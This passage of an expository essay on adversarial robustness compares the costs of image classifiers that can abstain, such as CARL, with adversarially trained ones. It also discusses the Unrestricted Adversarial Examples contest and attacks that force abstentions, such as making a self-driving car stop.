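Tramèr's factor of two is a real gain, since a system that may abstain could in principle resist changes twice as large. Abstaining also replaces some wrong answers with requests for help. With Chow's costs of 1 for a wrong label and $d$ for an abstention, the adversarially trained classifier that never abstains has an average cost of 0.229 per image on ordinary images. CARL at $\lambda = 1$ has an average cost of $0.018 + 0.30d$, which is lower whenever $d$ is below 0.70. Under attack, the classifier's average cost is 0.509. CARL's is at most $0.358 + 0.642d$, even if it abstains on every image that doesn't fool it, and this is lower than the classifier's when $d$ is below about 0.24. For a hospital that can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, $d$ may well be that low.

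These figures apply only to small changes. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Defenders submit classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles and may abstain, but must still answer on most ordinary pictures. Attackers may submit any image that unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle, and they win if the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. A gate therefore can't stop valid attacks by rejecting images of other things, though the rules let it reject birds and bicycles that look strange. Tramèr's construction doesn't apply directly, because it needs a measure of distance between images and a limit on that distance.

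An attacker can also do the reverse and make a gate reject relevant images. Tramèr counts a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defence, however often it happens, as do Laidlaw and Feizi. But Laidlaw and Feizi also suggest that a self-driving car stop or hand over control whenever its classifier abstains. An attacker who can trigger abstentions could then force the car to do either.
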